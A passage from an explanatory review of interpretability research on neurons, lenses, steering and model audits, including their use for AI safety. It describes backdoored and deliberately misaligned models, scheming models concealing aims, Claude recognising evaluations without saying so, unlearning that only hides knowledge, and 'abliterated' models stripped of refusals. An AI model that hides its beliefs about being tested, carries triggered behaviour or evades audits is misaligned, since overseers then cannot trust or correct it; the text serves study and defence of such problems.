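These figures are consistent with the claim that most individual neurons are understandable, but they weaken the idea that sparsity makes large models easy to read. A person could accurately describe all 286,000 neurons and still not follow how they jointly produce one word. Circuits for narrow tasks are much smaller, such as the roughly 200 neurons for verb agreement. This is because they only have to explain a choice between two words, with everything else held at its average, whereas the sparsity test has to preserve the whole prediction.

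The study also recalculates the Goodfire figure. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but left the shared expert untouched. Including the shared expert's neurons raises the share kept to about 18% of all active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, keeping 12% was enough to stay within the same loss. By this measure, the model is still sparse, and sparser than the dense Gemma models, but the difference is smaller than it is with the 7.8% figure.

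Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may look selective partly because of the router, which chooses the experts for each token. If a router sent an expert only text about sport, every neuron in that expert would have its strongest activations on text about sport, even if it could also respond to other topics. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself, so the explanation may not apply there.

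The basic finding about sparsity was not new either. inneratom-ai credits the neuron circuits of Arora and colleagues as foundational. Even those sparse circuits had too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and describing each neuron well solves only part of that problem.

### What a neuron adds to the model

The dispute so far has mostly concerned what activates a neuron. Shone and Dunlap, in work for the Anthropic Fellows Program published in November 2026, instead looked at what neurons contribute to the output. They revisited three common objections to using neurons:

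| Objection | Finding |
|---|---|
| A neuron activates on unrelated inputs | It adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer |
| Representations change from layer to layer | A neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers |
| A fact depends on many neurons | This is usually true, but the neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact |

To interpret a neuron's output, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, introduced that July in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) loosely defines a lens as a way of turning a model's activations into something a person can partly interpret, usually a list of tokens with scores.

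The simplest approach treats a neuron's output vector *w* as if it were already at the end of the model. Each token in the vocabulary has a vector *t*, and its score is the dot product *t*·*w*. This can be misleading for a neuron in an early layer, because later layers will respond to *w* and change its effect. The J-lens takes the later layers into account:

score = *t*·(*Jw*)

The matrix *J* describes how a small change to the residual stream at a given layer usually changes the stream at the end of the network. Researchers estimate it by measuring this effect at many token positions and averaging.

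Suppose there are only two dimensions, *w* and the vector for "blue" are both (1, 0), and the vector for "John" is (0, 1). The simple approach gives "blue" a score of 1 and "John" a score of 0. But if later layers usually turn (1, 0) into (0.2, 3), the J-lens gives "blue" a score of 0.2 and "John" a score of 3, so by this measure the neuron promotes "John".

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some token positions give very noisy estimates, which corrupt the average matrix *J*. Their improved version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, estimates a separate matrix for each group and combines the matrices with learned weights. The weights mostly serve to discard the bad groups. The J++ lens more reliably found the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning.

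Averaging also partly determines the answer in advance. A neuron's output vector is fixed, and so is *J* for a given layer, so the J-lens always gives a pole the same list of tokens. If later layers used the neuron's output for different purposes in different contexts, the list would not show it. Shone and Dunlap therefore also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers to see what changed.

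The "John" neuron shows how their finding and the first objection can both be true, since it promotes "John" in prompts that otherwise have little in common. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", meaning that the context determines whether and how strongly the neuron acts, but it always pushes along the same line. This makes the neuron's effect easier to describe than the conditions that activate it, since describing those conditions still requires accounting for the unrelated inputs.

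Because the same vector means roughly the same thing in most layers, researchers can compare neurons in different parts of the model without translating between layers. Moving a neuron's output to another layer tests this directly, though the match is approximate and some layers may be exceptions.

The result for facts is more mixed. Making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so the fact has no single location. Those neurons are still informative if they represent related concepts. But these concepts are often useful for other facts too, which makes it harder to change one fact without affecting related ones.

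### What counts as one concept?

The estimate that 90% of poles have one main job depends on which activations one counts. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron whose strongest activations are about the Titanic, while weaker ones include other voyages, steam engines and technologies of the period. Suppose such a neuron were active on 1,000 tokens in a sample, with these invented figures:

| Average activation | Tokens | What the text is about |
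|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20 | The Titanic |
| 6 | 60 | Other ships and voyages |
| 2 | 920 | Steam engines and other technology |

If only activations of at least 8 count, the neuron responds to a single topic. If the strongest 10% count, the sample contains 100 tokens, of which 20 concern the Titanic, 60 other voyages and 20 steam engines. If every activation counts but is weighted by its size, the Titanic accounts for only about 8% of the total. Someone could therefore describe the same neuron as "the Titanic", "sea travel" or "the steam age".

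Cammarata acknowledges that the number depends on the activation threshold, and that including weak activations mostly adds related things. When only strong activations counted, about 97% of the neurons in the small sets Cammarata examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures. The essay gives an overall number mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one.

Tigges and colleagues' results suggest that strong activations matter most, which is a reason to give them more weight. However, activations above the 97th percentile are still 3% of the total, or 300,000 for every 10 million tokens. That is probably far more than the number of tokens that would mention the Titanic. So even if this range matters most, a description of the top 20 examples may not cover it.

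The tools can also make a neuron seem less coherent than it is. The Titanic neuron appeared to respond to unrelated things because the tool used only the text before each token. In these cases, the neuron was often detecting that "boat" was about to come next.

A second choice is how finely to divide concepts. Cammarata gives the example of closely related idioms in two languages, which could count as one concept or two. Tigges and colleagues accept that whether a neuron is polysemantic can depend on such choices. They prefer to classify neurons by their role in the computation, and still conclude that some are genuinely polysemantic. The "John" neuron has one role if it is described as promoting a name, but two if it is described as recalling facts about software and facts about the Bible.

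There may be no correct number of concepts, but researchers can still test whether a short description predicts a neuron's activity, including on similar texts that should not activate it. "The Titanic" would fail on weak activations, while "sea travel" would predict activity on many ships that the neuron does not respond to. If a neuron's meanings were truly arbitrary, no short description would do well and a researcher would need a list. The description tests are therefore more informative than the 90% estimate, especially if future versions use these similar texts instead of random ones. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of the estimate itself.

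Another way to avoid counting concepts is to ask whether the same units appear in different models. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested this on residual stream coordinates in 12 language models. They gave pairs of models the same 627 sentences, matched each coordinate in one model with the most similar coordinate in the other, and checked the match on held-out sentences. They then randomly rotated the axes of one model and repeated the test.

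Rotating the original axes lowered the average correlation from 0.27 to 0.25, with a drop in all 12 pairs. If the axes were arbitrary, rotation should have made no difference. The original axes also matched brain activity in people reading the same sentences better than rotated axes did, with correlations of 0.065 versus 0.054 in one experiment and 0.071 versus 0.052 in another. The best rotation the researchers could find did better than the original axes, so they call the axes "partially canonical".

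The differences are small, and the units tested are in the residual stream rather than MLP neurons. Finding any effect there is notable, because there is less reason to expect the residual stream to have meaningful axes. de Varda and colleagues also point out that a unit can respond to several things in a way that a random mixture would not, which applies to neurons too. Running the same test on MLP activations would show whether independently trained models combine the same things in one neuron, without anyone having to decide whether those things are one concept.

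## Do safety goals require explaining a model part by part?

Making a model safer may not require reading a description of every neuron, even if most neurons have short, accurate ones. How much researchers need to explain depends on how they want to use the explanation, and people who disagree about interpretability often have different goals.

| Goal | What researchers must explain | What they can ignore |
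|---|---|---|
| Find the cause of one failure | The parts that produced it on the prompts in question | Most of the model |
| Monitor for a known behaviour | A signal that reliably accompanies the behaviour | How the model produces the signal |
| Rule out any dangerous behaviour | Everything that could affect the output on any input | Almost nothing |

### What each goal demands

To find the cause of a failure, a researcher can look for the units responsible, change them, and check whether the error disappears on new examples of the same mistake. Because this check tests the fix directly, gaps elsewhere in the explanation do little harm, and it matters less that other explanations might fit equally well.

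Monitoring can tolerate some misses if there are other safeguards. The podcast host Rob Wiblin interviewed Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, in July 2025. The interview summary suggests that picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time, would be good enough alongside other techniques. Suppose a harmful plan uses one concept at five separate moments. If the monitor has an independent 81% chance of detecting each use (0.9 × 0.9), it misses all five only 0.02% of the time. But if it never detects a particular 10% of concepts, it misses about 10% of such plans however many times they use the concept, so it matters a great deal which concepts it misses.

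Ruling out any dangerous behaviour is much harder, because it requires a claim about inputs that nobody has tried. Llama 3.1 8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁵¹ possible ten-token prompts. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million, a tester who tries 100,000 random prompts has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Over a billion uses, the model would still misbehave about 1,000 times. An explanation of the model's parts might reveal the problem without a prompt that triggers it, but only if the explanation covers parts that are rarely active.

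A part-by-part explanation would also have to cover weak activations. If leaving them out raised the loss by 5 nats on only one token in 10,000, the average loss would rise by 0.0005 nats. Tigges and colleagues measured this kind of average when they removed weak activations, so their result is weak evidence of what those activations do on rare prompts.

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between researchers from soon after *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared, one participant argues that an explanation of a large model needs to account for about 99% of its performance, because much weaker models already achieve most of that performance. In an invented example, a model that ignores context has a loss of 7, a small old model has 3.2, and a large new one has 2. The small model achieves 76% of the improvement from 7 to 2, so an explanation that also achieved 76% might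 cover none of the abilities that only the large model has. The participant roughly estimates that an explanation that accounted for less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would perform only as well as GPT-3.5.

Tracing circuits made of SAE features means inserting SAEs at several layers, which may make the model perform even worse than inserting one does (Bushnaq 2024, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*).

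The main objection in the dialogue is that large models may be better mostly because they get a few crucial things right, and an explanation could capture those things while scoring badly on average. This is possible, but the average score wouldn't show whether it had happened. The ablations used in the test may also cause some of the missing performance.

Existing explanations of single parts fall well short of 99%. The participants estimate that code doing only strict induction would recover perhaps 10% to 20% of what induction heads contribute to a model's performance. One of the best-explained parts is a head in GPT-2 small that suppresses copying. Restricting it to roughly that behaviour kept 77% of its effect, but restricting it to a more specific version of the explanation kept only 30% to 40%. These estimates are about three years old, but newer figures are also far below 99%. Shilov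 and colleagues' groups of neurons, for example, passed causal tests on only 10.3% of prompts.

### Full understanding as a long-term aim

Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, argues that researchers should still aim to understand models completely. Behaviour alone may not distinguish an honest model from a scheming one, which cooperates for now while concealing other aims. Gao compares studying behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, where each run reveals only a little and the partial picture can mislead. A debugger lets the programmer inspect the program's state directly, which quickly exposes wrong assumptions.

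Gao's other main argument is that understanding why a safety method works helps developers predict whether it will work on future models, which may be very different from current ones. A method that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning.

Gao also thinks the field can measure progress towards this goal. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest available tests, so there is plenty of room to improve. Wang and colleagues' indirect object circuit has 26 heads, each with 64 channels, whereas Gao reports that circuits in the sparse models explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons. The test of the sparse circuits was also slightly stricter, because it replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over the whole training text, not just over prompts for the task. Gao acknowledges that the comparison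 is imperfect, since the sparse models were built to be interpretable. A possible next step is to build a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018. Such a model might reveal patterns that also occur in larger models.

Critics reply that no person could keep every detail of a large model in mind. A person might only need to answer one question at a time, but would still have to show that no other part of the model makes the answer wrong. Backup heads and negative heads make this hard in practice. If good but incomplete evidence is enough, it is unclear how the ambitious approach differs from a more practical one.

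The answer depends partly on the time allowed. A research programme that might succeed after ten years, with a lot of help from AI, can reasonably look weak today. The chance of later success is a good reason to fund some ambitious work, but it doesn't help a developer who has to decide whether to release a model this month.

### Judging interpretability by its use

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind have moved away from trying to reverse engineer whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that the team now chooses problems that seem important for making advanced AI go well, and measures progress on proxy tasks. A proxy task is a test researchers can run now that stands in for the eventual goal, such as finding a flaw deliberately trained into a model.

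*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and designing something more complicated only when these fail. It also allows for research driven by curiosity, but advises setting a time limit on it and then checking the findings on a proxy task.

The team changed direction partly because it found that SAE features were worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful prompts. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) also draws on Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use, so researchers want to know how it behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested. Simple steering worked better for this than more complex methods.

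Proxy tasks risk rewarding methods that suit only today's problems. A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that it is almost impossible to predict how the most important discoveries will be useful. The reader's example is Newton, who could not have planned mechanics around its applications, especially before inventing the theory. The comparison is a little unfair to the pragmatic position, which allows for exploration, but a time limit would still exclude a project that took decades to become useful.

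*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to comparing interpretability methods with simple baselines. Work on a model's internals has overhead that the baselines don't, yet it has to outperform them, so the comparison favours work that improves the score over work that produces understanding. This is appropriate when the goal is to catch harmful prompts. It becomes a problem if researchers also use the scores to decide which methods might one day rule out hidden behaviour, because few current tasks measure that.

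### Can a complex system be reduced to readable mechanisms?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that years of effort have produced little insight into how AI systems behave because the field wrongly assumes that such complex systems can be reduced to mechanisms a person can understand. Weather forecasters, by comparison, predict storms from quantities such as pressure and temperature, without tracking individual molecules.

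An earlier essay, *The limited upside of interpretability*, gives a more specific reason for doubt. An advanced AI interacting with its environment may be computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no quicker way to find out what it will do than to run it. If so, even perfect knowledge of its parts would not make its behaviour quicker to predict. According to the essay, coarser models, which leave out most of the detail, have a more realistic chance of making predictions that hold in new situations.

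The sparsity results give this view some support, because a large model needs more neurons for a single token than anyone could follow. But people can understand some mechanisms inside a complex system, such as the 28 neurons that help Llama add numbers. Cammarata is optimistic that AI agents can study far more of a network's neurons and circuits than people could. This would reduce the human effort needed, but people would still have to decide whether to trust the agents' conclusions.

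Irreducibility is also a limited objection, because it concerns predicting everything a system will do, whereas someone looking for the cause of a failure already knows what happened. Weather forecasters know that their coarse models work because they can check their predictions every day. A coarse model of an AI system can be checked the same way on common behaviour, but not on a behaviour that appears once in a million prompts.

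### Directions instead of parts

Representation engineering, which Zou and colleagues named and set out in a 2023 paper, studies patterns across a whole layer and doesn't ask what each neuron does. A typical study of honesty goes as follows:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether they tell the model to answer honestly or dishonestly.
2. Record the model's activations on both and find a direction *d* that separates them.
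3. To monitor honesty, measure *r*·*d*, where *r* is the residual stream on a new prompt. To steer the model, replace *r* with *r* + α*d*, where α sets the strength.

This approach suits monitoring well, which needs only a signal and a way to test it. It isn't always the best option for steering. In *AxBench*, prompting beat every other steering method tested, including SAE features and the method Zou and colleagues used to find directions. However, a prompt can't replace a monitor, and someone trying to misuse a model can also write prompts.

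Representation engineering usually relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents high-level concepts as directions. If so, adding two directions should combine their concepts, and increasing a direction's coefficient α should strengthen its concept. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) reports clear exceptions in commonly used language models. One steering vector made a model do a different task at each of four strengths. In another experiment, two vectors each steered the model towards their own task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated one.

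Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, so the experiments show that a model can respond to a direction in very nonlinear ways, not that it usually does. Hewitt accepts that linear probes and steering often work well, but recommends testing each intervention thoroughly instead of trusting the theory. For example, a steering vector tested at α = 2 may not give more of the same effect at α = 4.

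The same caution applies to neurons, because a neuron's output vector is also a direction that the model adds at different strengths. Researchers who don't explain a model part by part therefore still have to work out how a signal affects the rest of the model.

### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

In their second post, from November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful for practical safety work. Unlike probes and most steering vectors, neurons can be used without labelled examples. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked neurons that fitted the task, based on the passages that activated each neuron most, its automatically generated description, and the tokens it promotes according to the J-lens.

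| Use | How the neurons did |
|---|---|
| Detecting harmful text | Generally better than keyword or similarity search, usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples |
| Steering behaviour | About as well as trained methods |
| Auditing finetuned models | Helped an auditor find hidden behaviours |

The detection result fits the idea that no single neuron represents harmful text. A trained classifier can weigh many signals, while a neuron chosen from its description may cover only part of the category. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread contains a similar comparison for classifiers that detect text about bioweapons. Learned features had advantages in a few situations, but classifiers trained directly on the activations were a strong baseline and much simpler. There is therefore little reason to use individual units as detectors when labelled examples exist. Neurons are more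 promising for detecting new kinds of misuse that have no labelled examples yet.

For steering, the researchers used neurons' output vectors, with *w* replacing *d* in the formula above. This drops the gate, which normally controls when the neuron acts, so the experiment tests what a neuron adds but provides little evidence about whether the description of what activates it is right. An earlier study, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, kept neurons' activations and looked for the neurons responsible for a model's safe behaviour. It identified about 5% of neurons and could restore safety by patching only those. In a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, 5% would be about 23,000 neurons, few enough for a targeted intervention but far too many to examine one by one.

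### Auditing a finetuned model

Finetuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller dataset. It can introduce behaviours that the developer doesn't know about, so Shone and Dunlap compared every neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. They worked with models that researchers had deliberately given one of three flaws:

- A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger.
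- Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that results from training on a narrow set of bad examples.
- Subliminal learning is when a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs, although the outputs seem to have nothing to do with the trait.

The comparison helped the researchers find the neurons behind the trained behaviour, and they built auditing methods that could find the behaviour from the weights. With these methods, an auditor doesn't have to guess the trigger, as they would when testing prompts. The researchers also found that finetuning reuses what neurons already did in the original model, so descriptions written before finetuning may still help afterwards, which would save a lot of work.

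The method needs an original model for comparison, so it can't reveal a problem that the original already had. Researchers also planted the flaws, and a flaw that arose by accident might change more neurons by smaller amounts. Success in these cases is strong evidence that neurons can help an auditor find some hidden behaviours, but it doesn't show that a model has none when an audit finds nothing.

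The same post used neurons to study unlearning, which is training meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. This matters because someone might be able to recover hidden knowledge even if the model passes a test of its outputs.

### Interpretability in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's researchers used a new interpretability method in their alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which trains two copies of the model being studied. One learns to turn a vector from the residual stream into a written explanation, and the other learns to rebuild the vector from that text. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

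The explanations revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. They also helped the researchers diagnose other behaviours relevant to safety. In a separate test, AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with access to the explanations did better than the baselines, and could succeed even without the model's training data.

The training does not directly reward the text for being true or readable, so a fluent explanation can contain things the model never represented. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* also objects that nobody can trace which part of a vector led to which part of the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues addressed this by checking their case studies with independent methods, such as changing the prompt or using other interpretability techniques.

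This audit did not explain the model part by part. The method describes what a vector contains at one point, without identifying the neurons that produced that content or the circuit that uses it. That was enough to discover that Claude sometimes recognized that it was being tested. This finding is closer to the first two goals than to the third. To show that a model never conceals the belief that it is being tested, the researchers would have needed to examine every relevant activation and trust every explanation.

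### Do results on ordinary text carry over to unusual prompts?

testingthewaters argues that recent results on neurons matter less for safety than they seem to. One of the original reasons for studying circuits was that large models do unexpected things, sometimes years after their release, and researchers hoped to explain these behaviours or even anticipate them. A good description of a neuron on ordinary text doesn't show that this is possible. The post also recommends testing explanations on system prompts and on the documents that developers use to shape a model's character, because training may give these texts special emphasis.

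More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has altered them to stop them refusing requests. Whoever alters a model this way could also add a backdoor. In *Ghost Hunt*, a related paper also from November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to use steering to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They built one direction from six general questions that Anthropic had used to detect models with backdoors, but steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but someone who has downloaded a suspicious model doesn't know the trigger.

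This partly supports the argument, because a direction found without the unusual prompt failed to control the model's behaviour on that prompt. But a signal can be good for detecting a behaviour and useless for stopping it, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's results with its detector. The experiment also didn't test descriptions of neurons. Comparing weights, as Shone and Dunlap did, might find such a backdoor without the trigger, although the auditor would have to separate the backdoor's effects from those of the abliteration.

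Results for probes are mixed. In a small pilot with Gemma 2 2B, *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved* reports that a linear probe fell to chance on data unlike its training data. The probe's Brier score, a measure of prediction error, was 0.501, compared with 0.104 for predictions based on the model's visible behaviour. Yet Google DeepMind's probe for harmful intent held up well on new jailbreaks. Whether a probe still works on new prompts appears to depend on the signal it detects and on how the prompts differ from its training data, so neither result can replace a test on the prompts of interest.

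For neurons, the argument is stronger against descriptions of what activates them than against descriptions of what they add. An unusual prompt can activate a neuron in a way that no ordinary text does. Llama's addition neurons are a mild example, because descriptions based on ordinary text mostly missed their role in arithmetic. But even on a very strange prompt, a neuron can only add or subtract a multiple of its output vector *w*, although later layers might respond to it differently.

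Researchers could take a model with a planted backdoor, describe its neurons using only ordinary text, then add the trigger and measure how well the descriptions predict the neurons' activations and effects. If the descriptions were much less accurate with the trigger than without it, high scores on ordinary text would be a poor guide to the cases that safety researchers worry about most.
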